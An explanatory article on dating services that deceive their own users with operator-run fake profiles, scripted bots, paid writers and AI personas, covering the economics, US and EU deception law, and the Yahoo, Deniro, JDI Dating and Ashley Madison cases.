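# Chatbots and fake profiles that services run to deceive their own users for profit

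## How services earn money from fake correspondents

Some online services, especially dating sites, send their users messages from people who do not exist. The company that runs the service (the operator) invents the profiles and controls what they write to make users pay or stay longer. The first lawsuits over the practice date from 2005. Since then, operators have moved from invented personal ads to automated scripts, hired writers and now language models, but how they make money has changed much less.

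*Dating with Scambots* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical sequence on one of the Android dating apps the researchers had collected the year before. Registration took a few taps, and within five minutes seven accounts, all showing attractive women, had written to the new user. Two of them sent the same question ("Where are you from?") in the same minute. The researchers wrote to one account and got an unrelated answer. The app then required them to buy a month's premium service, for about seven US dollars, before they could continue. As soon as they paid, the accounts stopped writing, and no new ones contacted them.

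The team then bought premium service on 22 such apps, one from each family of near-identical apps they had found, for roughly 176 dollars in all. Replies stopped after payment on all 22. The team had chosen apps that looked fraudulent, so this result does not represent dating apps in general; they counted about 6 per cent of the dating apps in the collection as fraudulent. They did not see the operators' servers, so they inferred that software wrote the messages from the timing, the recycled photographs and the irrelevant answers. The inference is strong for the three apps whose own files contained the message templates.

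### Who is writing

An operator-run persona is an account that looks like an independent person but that the operator controls. The simplest form is a static invented profile with a photograph, a first name and a short description. It never writes to anyone, but it makes the search results look full, and a user may pay for the chance to write to it.

A scripted bot is software that sends prewritten messages by fixed rules, such as a greeting two minutes after registration and a follow-up the next evening. Each extra message costs the operator almost nothing, but the script rarely anticipates a user's second question. A paid writer, a worker who sends messages for the operator under an invented or borrowed identity, can keep answering questions but expects wages. An AI persona, whose messages come from a language model, removes most of that trade-off because it can follow a conversation without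 a paid writer. Operators can also combine these forms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a dating-app network that kept real people on hand for the live video calls its AI personas could not make.

Fake profiles run by a service differ from romance scams in who controls the account, and much of the law also depends on that distinction. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam as a trick to make people hand over money to a romantic partner who does not exist. The money goes to a fraudster who uses the platform but does not run it. When the service runs the persona, the user pays the service its posted price for the chance to talk. Both can use the same techniques. OpenAI banned a scam network in Cambodia that combined hand-prompted ChatGPT messages with an automated chatbot, and a service could work the same way.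 Both can also earn the service money, because an outsider's flattering message can sell a subscription even when the service had no part in writing it.

An AI companion, a chatbot offered as a friend or partner, falls outside the definition for another reason. The user may grow attached to it and the operator may charge for it in the same ways, but the operator presents it as software.

### What each way of charging rewards

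Operators use every persona they run to bring the user to a payment gate, the point at which the user must pay to read, answer or continue a conversation. How an operator charges determines what kind of correspondent it needs.

Some services charge a monthly subscription to reply to messages. JDI Dating, a British operator, sent its free members messages that they could answer only by subscribing. Once a new subscriber has paid, further messages earn the operator nothing until the next month's payment. The operator therefore needs only one persuasive message, and it spends least by sending nothing more after the user subscribes. Most of the apps that Hu and colleagues tested fit this model. Free users could not reply at all on more than 70 per cent of the apps tested and could send at most three messages on the rest. An operator that wants renewals has some reason to continue the fake correspondence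 into the second month, though a subscriber who forgets to cancel an automatic renewal pays without further persuasion.

When a service charges by the message, the user buys a bundle of credits and spends some on each message. The operator therefore earns most from a conversation that continues indefinitely and never leads to a meeting. If the persona ends every message with a question, the operator earns more each time the user answers. A user who proposes a meeting is a problem for the operator, because an invented woman cannot turn up and a real meeting would end the paid conversation.

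Under a refillable quota, the user gets an allowance of messages or matches and pays to refill it. The network that Anthropic described sold refills for in-app coins. Like credits, a quota rewards the service for endless conversation, but the first allowance is free, so the user is already in the middle of a conversation when the service asks for payment.

If a service charges a subscription to continue a conversation, a simple script is good enough, because it only has to keep up the exchange for a few messages before the user is asked to pay. Services that sell message credits need to keep users talking so that they buy more. Scripts are of little use for such long conversations, so before language models these services needed paid writers.

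### Empty rooms and lopsided ones

A dating service sells access to other people, but when it launches it has no users. The first people to join find no one to meet and leave. An honest service can address this with a subsidy. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish, 2024) reviews a long line of economic work on platforms that use low prices or payments to attract one group whose presence benefits another. A familiar example is free entry for women at nightclubs.

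Their own model concerns rewards in crypto tokens, not dating. In it, people who open accounts only to collect a reward can leave genuine users better off, provided that what they do for the reward, such as supplying liquidity, inventory or data, is useful in itself. An invented dating profile doesn't meet that condition, because the useful thing a member brings to a dating service is a person to meet. A fake profile raises what newcomers believe the service is worth without raising its actual worth. Services are tempted to use fake profiles because they cost far less than a subsidy.

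A new dating service may outgrow a shortage of people to write to, but the shortage is permanent on a service where men far outnumber women. *Swipe right this Valentine's Day* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, puts the users of online dating services in the UK at 61 per cent men and 39 per cent women. (The services include Grindr, which serves mainly gay men, so the imbalance where men look for women is probably somewhat smaller.) Many men on such a service will wait a long time for an answer, and an operator can sell conversations most easily to them. The apps that Hu and colleagues tested fit this pattern. The researchers registered a man and a woman on each app where they could. Between two and fourteen accounts approached the man, while on almost every app nobody approached the woman. Some of the apps set every new user's sex to male and offered no way to change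 it.

### The arithmetic

The operator's incentive fits on one line. Conversion here means a free user's first payment.

*gain per free user = (added chance of conversion × revenue per payer) − cost of the messages*

The word "added" matters. Some free users would have paid anyway, and the persona earns the operator nothing from them.

In an example with invented numbers, 3 in 100 free users pay when the operator leaves them alone, and 5 in 100 pay after a fake persona has written to them. Each paying user brings in $40. The persona is a scripted bot that sends each free user ten messages at a tenth of a cent each. The messages raise the chance of payment by 0.02, so the operator gains (0.02 × $40) − $0.01, or 79 cents per free user. That comes to $790,000 on a million registrations, even though 95 in 100 of the users who got the messages never paid. If a paid writer produces the same ten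 messages at 10 cents each, with the same effect, the cost rises to $1 and the operator loses 20 cents per free user. The break-even point is 8 cents a message. An operator with human writers would do better to reserve them for users who have already paid, while a language model that writes for less than 8 cents a message makes it profitable to message every free user.

When a service charges for messages through credits or a quota, its revenue from each paying user rises with the number of messages. The operator profits from prolonging a conversation as long as the price of a message exceeds the cost of replying to it.

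Operators can cut costs further by sharing profiles between apps. Hu and colleagues compared three apps within one family and found the same profiles on all three. In another family, about 95 per cent of the profile photographs overlapped. They also found code that used an app's name to decide whose payment account received the user's money, which suggests that developers were selling the same app to several publishers. They estimated the whole trade's revenue at between 200 million and 2 billion dollars, a range too wide to show much more than that the trade was not small.

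The formula leaves out the refunds, lost renewals, damages and fines that can follow when users find out. For many products, the fear of losing repeat customers does much to keep sellers honest. In its policy statement on deception, the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission or FTC (1983), observed that sellers have little incentive to mislead about cheap things that people buy often and can easily judge. A month of dating messages is cheap but very hard to judge. A man who has paid his seven dollars cannot tell whether a woman who stops writing has lost interest or was a script that has run out. Deterring this kind of deception therefore depends more on the law.

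### The legal tests

American law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the same 1983 statement sets out how the FTC decides what is deceptive. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, which means likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but the FTC (2016) repeated the test in much the same words in a policy statement on advertising that passes for something else.

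A message from an operator-run persona fairly clearly meets the FTC's test for deception because it implies that a real person is interested. The FTC need not show that the message fooled anyone, only that it was likely to. A company is not responsible for every outlandish misreading (the FTC's policy statement gives the example of a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark), but a dating-site user can reasonably assume that a message comes from someone who wants a date. Where a practice targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. Materiality is even easier to establish, because the FTC presumes it for claims about a product's central characteristics and for implied claims that the seller intended to make.

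Disclosing invented profiles in the terms of service may not protect an operator. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, and a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

Section 230, the other relevant American rule, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others. EFF's *Section 230* (2019), a one-page summary by a digital-rights group, describes the protection as broad but not absolute. It covers information from "another information content provider", and the U.S. Congress's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service can invoke the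 statute when a stranger writes the fake message, but if the operator's own script or employee writes it, the operator is the content provider and the message does not come from "another" one. The words "in part" leave room for dispute about cases in between, such as a message that an outsider wrote and the operator reworked.

Even a service with a good Section 230 argument may be unable to end a lawsuit early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the statute provides a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. It therefore dismissed early appeals by Meta and TikTok (opinion on FindLaw), which had sought to end thousands of social media addiction lawsuits (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026).

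European law reaches much the same result as the deception test by focusing on a practice's effect on the purchase. Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or otherwise deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. The recitals describe the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. But if a trader can foresee that a practice will sway only people who are especially susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. The directive also counts anyone acting on a trader's behalf as a trader, which includes paid writers. The consolidated text dated 27 September 2026 (European Union,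 2026) expressly includes digital services among the products it covers.

In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a "transactional decision" includes any decision directly related to whether or not to buy. Under that definition, a user who opens the upgrade page because of a message from an invented woman may have made a transactional decision before paying anything.

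## The first lawsuits and the JDI Dating case, 2005–2014

In the autumn of 2005, two men sued two of the largest American dating services, each claiming the company had faked romantic interest to keep him paying. Robert Anthony of Florida sued Yahoo in October, and Matthew Evans sued Match.com on 10 November. Neither man had much money at stake. According to Fox News' *Online Love Seekers Accuse Dating Sites of Deceptive Practices*, Match.com charged $29.99 a month, while Yahoo charged $19.95 for ordinary dating and $34.95 for a service for people who wanted a serious relationship.

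Evans had gone on two dates with a woman he met through Match.com. He said she told him that the company employed her to send subscribers "winks" (prewritten signals of interest), exchange emails with them and go out with them so that they would renew. He and four other plaintiffs also alleged that staff or a computer program posed as interested members and sent winks to customers whose subscriptions were about to end. Match.com denied the allegations, and its press release, *Match.com Repudiates Baseless Lawsuit* (2005), cited a sworn statement in which the woman said she had never worked for the company.

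In *Evans v. IAC/Interactive Corp* (2007), Judge Fischer refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all subscribers. Their written declarations differed in many places from their answers under questioning, and Evans admitted he had no knowledge of some of what he had declared. The refusal mattered because few people can afford to sue over $30 a month on their own.

Subscribers who noticed odd patterns on these sites could not tell who was behind them. Two of the Match.com plaintiffs noticed that winks became more frequent towards the end of a subscription. A third kept receiving different profiles with identical photographs. A lack of replies was also hard to interpret. Trish McDermott, who had helped to start Match.com and had since moved to another dating company, gave Fox News the example of a user who wrote to 100 people and got one answer. That user might conclude that most of the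 profiles were fake, she said, when the other 99 people hadn't paid for the right to reply. Repeated photographs are better evidence of fake profiles, but romance scammers reuse photographs as readily as site operators do.

### Anthony v. Yahoo!

Anthony's complaint listed 23 profiles that he believed to be false, with user names and excerpts. Some shared phrases too unusual for several people to have written independently, and some used the same photograph for different identities. He alleged that Yahoo created such profiles to persuade people to join. He said that when a subscription was about to end, Yahoo sent the subscriber a fake profile presented as a potential "new match". He also accused Yahoo of circulating the profiles of real people whose subscriptions had expired, as though they were still available.

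Yahoo asked the court to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Judge Ronald Whyte's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2006) therefore did not determine what Yahoo had done.

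Yahoo's main defence to the fraud claims was that Section 230 ruled out any liability "based on profile content". Judge Whyte rejected that reading. Anthony accused Yahoo of creating the profiles, not of failing to delete them, and if he was right, Yahoo was itself the content provider. A company can both run a service and supply some of its content, so Section 230 protected Yahoo from liability for its users' profiles but not for any it had made itself.

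Whyte knew of no case in which a court had used Section 230 to protect a defendant accused of creating the unlawful content. The precedents he compared all concerned material created by someone other than the defendant. The closest was *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), in which a stranger used a woman's identity to make a false profile on the dating site Matchmaker.com. According to the Digital Media Law Project, she argued that the site had helped create the profile by supplying the multiple-choice questionnaire for it. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site.

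The expired profiles were a harder question because real users had written them. Whyte reasoned that Anthony was suing over how Yahoo presented the profiles, not over their content, and that by presenting them that way, Yahoo itself had suggested that these people were still available.

Eric Goldman, in *Yahoo Loses 230 Defense for its Dating Site*, agreed with the result, though he says he usually sides with the service in Section 230 disputes. He thought the expired profiles were the closer question and worried that plaintiffs might get around the statute by attacking some small label that a service attaches to its users' content. But he argued that a company should be held responsible for vouching for a profile it knows has expired. Goldman also pointed out that a plaintiff can always get past a Section 230 motion by alleging that the operator alone wrote the content. A procedural rule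 limits this by requiring a factual basis for such allegations, but a subscriber who can't see the operator's servers may have trouble finding one.

Anthony's contract claim failed because he could not point to any express term in which Yahoo promised not to create false profiles. Yahoo's guidelines described a way to "find and interact with other people" and compared the service to a real community, but Whyte read this as a description, not a promise. A rule against spam did not help Anthony either, because it restricted what subscribers could post. Whyte did allow Anthony to try again on the theory that Yahoo had broken an implied duty of good faith.

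The claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of Florida's consumer-protection statute all survived. Yahoo had objected that the fraud claims lacked detail, but Whyte found the 23 examples sufficient. In a footnote, he saw some merit in Yahoo's argument that, with so many potential matches on the service, Anthony might struggle to prove that any particular false profile had led him to join or stay.

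Anthony never had to prove his claim, because the case was settled. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions for Final Settlement Approval* (2008), Whyte approved a $4 million settlement because Yahoo's liability was in question, each class member had suffered minimal injury, and the lawyers had negotiated favourable restrictions on Yahoo's conduct. Anthony received $20,000 for his work on the case. The lawyers were to receive a quarter of what remained after costs, and the firm handling the claims warned that its own bill could reach $1 million. In that case, the lawyers would have received about $730,000, leaving at most $2.2 million for subscribers, few of whom had applied.

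One class member objected that the class was getting practically nothing. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected his appeal in *Robert Anthony v. England* (2010), a short unpublished decision on the settlement's fairness.

A parallel case in Quebec settled for less money. Under the Consumer Law Group's *Settlement Agreement and Release*, reached in 2010, Yahoo denied wrongdoing and offered up to 36 Canadian dollars to each paying member who claimed. The total, including legal fees, could not exceed 109,620 Canadian dollars. Claimants only had to state that they had seen a profile that seemed to exist for a purpose other than dating. Nobody had to establish whether Yahoo or an outsider had posted it.

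### The problem of reliance

In the footnote, Whyte anticipated the main obstacle to later private suits. A plaintiff who claims fraud must usually show reliance, meaning that he believed the false statement and acted on it. One man may be able to show this from his own messages and payments, but showing it for hundreds of thousands of men at once is much harder.

*Badella v. Deniro Marketing*, filed in 2010, involved allegations similar to those in the JDI case. The plaintiffs alleged that Deniro's adult dating sites sent each new free member many prewritten messages that appeared to come from attractive women, which he could answer only by paying $25 to $30 a month. They also alleged that the company paid writers, each controlling hundreds of invented profiles, to answer men who wrote back. Balasubramani (2011) reported in *Class Action Brought by “Lonely and Vulnerable” Men Against Online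 Cupid Site* that the judge let the suit proceed in January 2011.

Deniro answered that it had disclosed the practice. Its terms explained that the letters "OC", for "Online Cupid", marked profiles that were not real. The plaintiffs called the mark nearly imperceptible and alleged that most of the fake profiles didn't carry it. Judge Breyer (2011), in *Badella et al v. Deniro Marketing, LLC et al*, recognised that the missing marks weakened the company's defence. The terms would not have helped a member identify an unmarked fake profile, and reading them might well have left him worse off, since they gave him a reason to trust every profile without the mark.

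In November 2011, Breyer still refused to let the case go forward as a class action, though he allowed the plaintiffs to ask again. Reliance could differ from man to man, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had offered no plan for trying such a large case. Deniro argued that members joined for many reasons, including videos and webcam shows, and that 44 per cent did not cancel after the first month. The 44 per cent figure is weak evidence of satisfaction, because a man who still believed the messages were real also had a reason to stay.

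Private plaintiffs also lost when they accused a service only of tolerating other people's fakes. Subscribers sued Match.com for not vetting profiles or removing inactive ones, but the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected their remaining claim under Texas consumer law, according to the ABA Journal's *5th Circuit tosses deceptive trade practice claim in suit against Match.com*.

The FTC faces fewer of these difficulties because it does not have to certify a class or, to show deception, prove that anyone relied on a fake message.

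### JDI Dating

In October 2014 the FTC (2014) announced its first law-enforcement action against an online dating service. The defendants were JDI Dating, a company based in England, and William Mark Thomas, who the agency said operated the business with it. They ran 18 websites, including cupidswand.com, flirtcrowd.com and findmelove.com.

Anyone could set up a free profile. As soon as users did, they began to receive messages that appeared to come from nearby members who were interested in a date, and notifications that somebody had sent them a wink. To reply, they had to buy a plan costing $10 to $30 a month, usually for a term of one to twelve months. Free members also could not read certain messages or see photographs at full size.

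JDI used the name "Virtual Cupids" for fake profiles it ran, with photographs and personal details that imitated real members. A scripted bot sent their messages. Truth in Advertising's *Feds Settle with Dating Websites over ‘Virtual Cupids’* quotes the complaint, which alleged that the messages went out "at specific intervals measured from the consumer's date of enrollment". In a post for businesses, the FTC gave the example of "HeidiHi", supposedly an easygoing woman from Arlington Heights who loved sporting events and spending time with her family.

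It is less clear how much of the correspondence was fake. The FTC's announcement described it as "almost always" fake, while the ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles* quoted a passage from the complaint that says only "in many instances".

JDI renewed subscriptions automatically unless members cancelled at least 48 hours before the term ended. It explained this only in dense text behind a "Terms and Conditions" link that members did not have to open to enrol. The FTC alleged that the company often ignored requests to cancel, or promised to cancel and kept charging.

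The FTC challenged JDI's billing under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 statute it had first enforced only a week earlier. ROSCA applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC alleged that JDI had violated all three requirements.

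ROSCA suited the JDI case because JDI kept charging members, through renewals, after fake messages had brought them in, though the statute has no rule about who may write to a dating-site member. A ROSCA claim also does not require proof that the profiles were fake. Congress gave a breach of ROSCA the same status as a breach of an FTC rule, so the statute offered another route to refunds. That route has mattered more since 2021, when the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's general power to recover money.

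### Applying the deception test

JDI misled users by implication, with messages that included a photograph, a home town near the user's own and an expression of interest. The FTC charged JDI with misrepresenting the source of these messages. It treated JDI's failure to disclose renewal as a separate deception by omission.

JDI's best argument would have been that a reasonable consumer wouldn't be deceived, because a careful member could have opened the terms, learned what a Virtual Cupid was and looked for its symbol. But JDI had designed the profiles to look genuine, and most reasonable people don't read every linked page before answering a flirtatious message.

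The deception was almost certainly material to users' decisions to pay, because JDI required them to pay before they could reply to a message. JDI's terms, as Truth in Advertising quoted them, described the programme as an effort to promote "broader user, member and/or subscriber activity", which suggests that the company expected the messages to change what people did. The FTC also alleged that the fakes caused many users to upgrade, though its announcement gave no number.

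### The "v" inside the "c"

JDI had labelled each Virtual Cupid's fake profile with a small "v" inside a larger "C" in the top right part of the profile. In theory, this gave JDI a better defence than Deniro's, because the FTC did not accuse it of leaving fake profiles unmarked. JDI could have argued that it had disclosed every fake profile and that any member could look up what the symbol meant.

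The FTC answered that users were unlikely to see the symbol, "much less understand" it. To learn what it meant, a member had to open the sender's profile, notice a mark that the agency described in a business post as nearly microscopic, suspect that it mattered, and then find the explanation in the terms. Two letters in a circle don't suggest a computer program to anyone who doesn't already know what they mean, and could as easily be a badge for verified members.

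Members also saw the symbol too late, because the wink or message had already given them a false impression by the time they reached the profile. According to the complaint, as the ABA Journal reported it, in many instances free members could not see the symbol without paying, so it could not inform their decision to pay.

The settlement took the form of a court order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014), which set out what JDI would have to do instead and defined "clear and conspicuous" disclosure at length. On a website or in an app, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so a link that users can ignore is not enough. Its size, contrast with the background, position and time on screen must make it stand out enough for an ordinary consumer to notice, read and understand it. It must use understandable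 language, and nothing else in the communication may contradict or soften it.

The last condition is the hardest for an operator-run persona to satisfy. A plain notice that some profiles are virtual would satisfy the conditions on size and wording. But if the next thing the user sees is a message from HeidiHi saying she hopes to meet, that message arguably contradicts the notice.

### What the order banned and what it left alone

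The order permanently barred JDI and Thomas from misrepresenting any material fact about anything they sold, and it specifically named the claim that messages on their dating service came "from the actual people depicted". That wording would also cover a paid writer working behind somebody else's photograph. Most of the other terms concerned billing:

- Before taking payment details for a renewing subscription, JDI had to state the price, the length of any trial, the deadline for cancelling and the way to cancel.
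- Customers had to accept renewal through a separate action such as ticking a box, with the costs displayed right beside it.
- JDI had to honour refund and cancellation requests that complied with its policies, and make cancelling as easy as signing up.
- It could not profit from the customer data it had already collected, except to go on serving current customers under the new rules.

JDI also had to report changes in its business for ten years, and the FTC kept the right to have its staff pose as customers.

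The order did not require JDI to stop using fake profiles, although the ABA Journal reported that JDI had agreed to do so. As Truth in Advertising noticed, JDI could keep its Virtual Cupids if it clearly disclosed, before a consumer agreed to enrol, that some communications would come from computer-generated profiles. The order did not expressly require a label on each fake message, so a new member might know that some admirers were invented without knowing which. It left open whether an unlabelled message would, after such a disclosure, breach the separate ban on misrepresenting who sent it. JDI could also keep charging members to reply.

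The defendants had to pay $616,165 within seven days. The FTC could use the money for refunds and related relief, and the rest would go to the US Treasury. At JDI's prices, the sum equals between 20,000 and 62,000 months of subscription. JDI claimed on its website to have 12 million customers and 20 new sign-ups a minute, according to *Online Dating Site Used Fake Profiles To Get Members To Upgrade Service* (2014). If those figures were true, the payment came to about five cents per customer, though many customers were presumably free members who had lost no money. If each new sign-up had brought in 79 cents, as in the invented example in the previous section, JDI would have earned the whole sum in 27 days at that rate.

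### What a settlement is worth as precedent

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to file the complaint together with the agreed order. The vote meant they had "reason to believe" JDI had broken the law, which is enough to bring a case but not to win one. JDI and Thomas neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Once the judge signed the order, it legally bound only the defendants and people acting with them. No court heard evidence about the Virtual Cupids or decided whether they were deceptive.

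The order was of limited use even to JDI's own customers. The defendants agreed that the FTC could treat the facts in the complaint as proven in its own later civil proceedings, for example if one of them filed for bankruptcy to avoid paying. They kept the right to contest every fact against anyone else, so a subscriber who sued JDI would still have had to prove that the profiles were fake.

The case still showed other operators what the FTC would sue over and what sort of disclosure it would accept, and a cautious company would take that seriously. But the JDI settlement did not bind judges in other cases, so a company willing to fight could argue in court that a symbol and a terms page were enough.

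*Anthony v. Yahoo!* carries more weight on the narrower question of Section 230, because a judge heard both sides and gave reasons. But it is one trial court's ruling on untested allegations, and other judges may follow or ignore it. The Ninth Circuit's later decision does not strengthen it, since the appeal concerned only the settlement and the lawyers' fees. Whyte's reasoning is also strongest where the operator wrote the whole profile. It is weaker where an outsider writes the message and the service uses it to sell a subscription, as the FTC later accused Match.com of doing.

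## Ashley Madison's fake profiles, 2015–2016

In the summer of 2015, hackers broke into Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs, and published its member records, source code and internal email. The site belonged to Avid Life Media, a Toronto company that later renamed itself ruby Corp. Outsiders could use the leak to work out how the company ran its fake female profiles and roughly how much money they brought in, whereas Yahoo's and JDI's customers had to guess what went on inside those companies.

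### How the engagers worked

A man who signed up in the United States saw a welcome message promising "thousands of women" in his city who wanted a discreet affair. When he searched for them, the results included profiles that Avid called "engagers". The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleged that Avid's staff had created these profiles. The site had 28,417 of them in 2014, all but three female.

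Staff built the engagers from the photographs and details of real members who had not used their accounts for at least a year. Avid used these profiles to send winks, automatic replies and stock phrases to members who had no credits. Those members could search the site and receive winks for free, but they had to pay before they could write back or start a live chat. The FTC alleged that they had no way to tell an engager from a real woman, whereas JDI Dating had marked its fake profiles with a tiny symbol.

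According to the complaint, people in the United States had created 18,981,464 profiles since 2002. Of these, 15,790,849 were male and 3,190,615 were female, a ratio of about five to one. The figures include abandoned profiles, so they don't give the ratio among people using the site at any one time.

According to the FTC, the practice ended in the US in August 2014. Avid commissioned a report from the accounting firm Ernst & Young and shared it with Reuters, whose story Fortune (2016) carried. Ernst & Young found that Avid had shut down its fake profiles in the US, Canada and Australia during 2014 and those in other countries by late 2015. But some American users kept exchanging messages with foreign bots until late 2015. Avid had apparently shut down the profiles country by country without stopping the remaining ones from messaging users in other countries.

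### From suspicion to evidence

Before the breach, a former employee in Canada had sued the company, saying she had injured her hands by typing 1,000 fake profiles in Portuguese in three months for the Brazilian market. The company said she had never made any fake profiles. The two sides settled out of court, and outsiders had no way to tell who was right.

On 12 July 2015, Avid's employees noticed a large file moving from one database to another. The next day, two customer-service computers displayed a demand that the company shut down Ashley Madison and a sister site. Avid kept both running, and on 18 and 20 August a group calling itself the Impact Team published information on more than 36 million customers. The second release also contained company emails and the site's source code, some of it corrupted.

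Annalee Newitz, then editor-in-chief of the technology site Gizmodo, downloaded the member database to find out how many of its 5.5 million female profiles belonged to real women. She found that about 10,000 accounts had email addresses at ashleymadison.com, and more than 9,000 of those were female. Another 80,805 had the internet address 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so they were probably created on Avid's own machines. Of these, 68,709 were female, although about 85 per cent of the profiles in the database were male.

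Those clues pointed to tens of thousands of fakes. Newitz drew a much larger conclusion from three fields that appeared to record when each member last checked their inbox, started a chat or replied to a message. Millions of men had dates in these fields, but hardly any women did. In the first article, published on 26 August, Newitz therefore estimated that about 12,000 women had actively used the site.

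Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison* appeared a day later and drew on the leaked emails. Avid's staff called the invented profiles "angels" and planned them market by market. In July 2013, a manager's status report listed 500 finished angels for India and gave deadlines for the Netherlands, Portugal and Hong Kong. When an employee asked whether he could reuse photographs in different states, a colleague told him not to, because members travelled and might notice the duplicates. Noel Biderman, the chief executive, complained that the process took too long and cost too much.

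### What the first article got wrong

Avid objected publicly that a reporter had misunderstood the fields (Fortune, 2015), and it was right. Two readers, the developer Jake Perkowski and a commenter using the name Mr. Falcon, traced the fields through the source code. The site's software filled them in whenever an engager contacted a member. Newitz then withdrew the figure of 12,000 in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*.

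| Field | First reading | Corrected reading | Men with a date | Women with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail_last_time | Member last checked the inbox | Bot last sent the member mail | 20.2 million | 1,492 |
| chat_last_time | Member last started a chat | Bot last chatted with the member | about 11 million | 2,400 |
| reply_mail_last_time | Member last replied to a message | Bot last sent the member a reply | 5.9 million | 9,700 |

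The counts stayed the same, but they turned out to measure the bots' behaviour instead of the members'. Women's fields were blank because Avid had aimed its bots almost entirely at men. Neither those fields nor the rest of the released database showed how often women used the site. The database held four tables, while the code referred to about 550, and none of the four logged messages between real people. Many women had also written to Newitz to say that they had used the site for years and enjoyed it.

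Despite the correction, Krebs on Security (2022), a well-known site on computer crime, repeated the withdrawn claim that members had regularly used fewer than one per cent of the female profiles.

The corrected reading was worse for Avid in one respect, because it showed that bots had emailed about 20 million of the 31 million men in the database. Each field stored only the latest contact, so the data don't show how many messages the bots sent. The total must have been at least 20 million and was probably far higher, since the code allowed many members to hear from a bot every few minutes.

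Perkowski also pointed out the field ishost, which was set to 1 on accounts that the bots used. Newitz found 70,572 such accounts, 70,529 of them female. That is about two and a half times the FTC's figure. The FTC counted engager profiles on the site in 2014, while Newitz counted every flagged account in a database stolen in 2015, which may have included retired ones. Neither explained the gap, but both counts put the number of Avid's fake profiles in the tens of thousands.

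The bots were crude. The chat software picked an opening from a short list that included several versions of "hi" and "anybody home? lol", and it had a few flirtatious lines ready if the man answered. According to one developer's comment, the software varied its starting times so that the engagers would not all appear at once. Another comment gave a schedule for mass mailings to new members, with messages to straight men going out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

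The FTC's complaint concerned messages to men without credits, but the code suggests that bots also targeted men who had already paid. A separate program handled customers who had bought a "guaranteed affair" for $250. As Newitz read the code, the bot chatted with the man, urged him to spend credits and then passed him to an outside "affiliate", possibly a business that supplied real people to chat with him. That would fit a service that earns more the longer a conversation lasts. An engineer also drafted a plan to pay real women 5 per cent of the profit from men they engaged, though Avid does not seem to have used it.

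### What the bots earned

Fortune (2016) reported that, according to internal documents found by Newitz, 80 per cent of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. This figure does not show how many of these men would have bought credits anyway.

A better estimate of the bots' share of revenue comes from Canada, where Avid turned them off in early 2011 and on again 14 months later. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* published graphs from an email thread between Biderman and the chief operating officer, Rizwan Jiwan. Revenue and the share of free users who became customers both fell sharply after Avid turned the bots off. When it turned them on again, revenue rose from roughly $60,000 to $110,500 a month. On those figures, the bots accounted for about 46 per cent of revenue when they were running.

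The two percentages measure different things, since monthly revenue includes repeat purchases by existing customers. The Canadian result also covers a couple of months at most after the restart, because the email thread dates from 26 April 2012. A backlog of free members who had never heard from a bot may have produced a temporary surge in that period. Even so, the fall and the recovery both suggest that the bots increased sales.

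This kind of evidence is directly relevant to whether the fakes were material under the FTC's deception test. The agency had announced no such figure in the JDI case, but Avid's managers had one in a graph.

### Which records prove operator control

Newitz's first mistake was to infer what a field recorded from its name. Reading the code that wrote to the field corrected it. Proving that an operator controls a fake account requires both the data and the code. Inactive profiles, missing replies and a shortage of women are weak evidence, because an honest but unpopular service would have them too.

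The ishost flag was much stronger evidence. Avid had used it to mark its own accounts, and a scammer's account would have had no reason to carry it. The code also showed software selecting flagged accounts and sending messages from them, which suggests they were not just harmless test accounts. Avid's developers had also exempted the engagers from the sweeps that removed spammers, which the company would probably not have done if it believed the accounts belonged to outsiders.

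Account-creation records support this. The number of female profiles apparently made on Avid's own machines, 68,709, is close to the 70,529 female accounts that carried the flag, although Newitz did not publish how many accounts were in both groups. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* also described a "fraud-to-engager tool" that produced new fakes from the data and photographs in old inactive accounts, which matches the FTC's description of where the profiles came from.

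None of these records shows who typed a particular message. The emails are the most useful source on that and on what managers knew. They show that Avid paid people to create profiles and chat with men, and that the chief executive took part in the discussions. Anyone investigating a service that uses paid writers would need records of the writers' instructions and payments as well as the account table.

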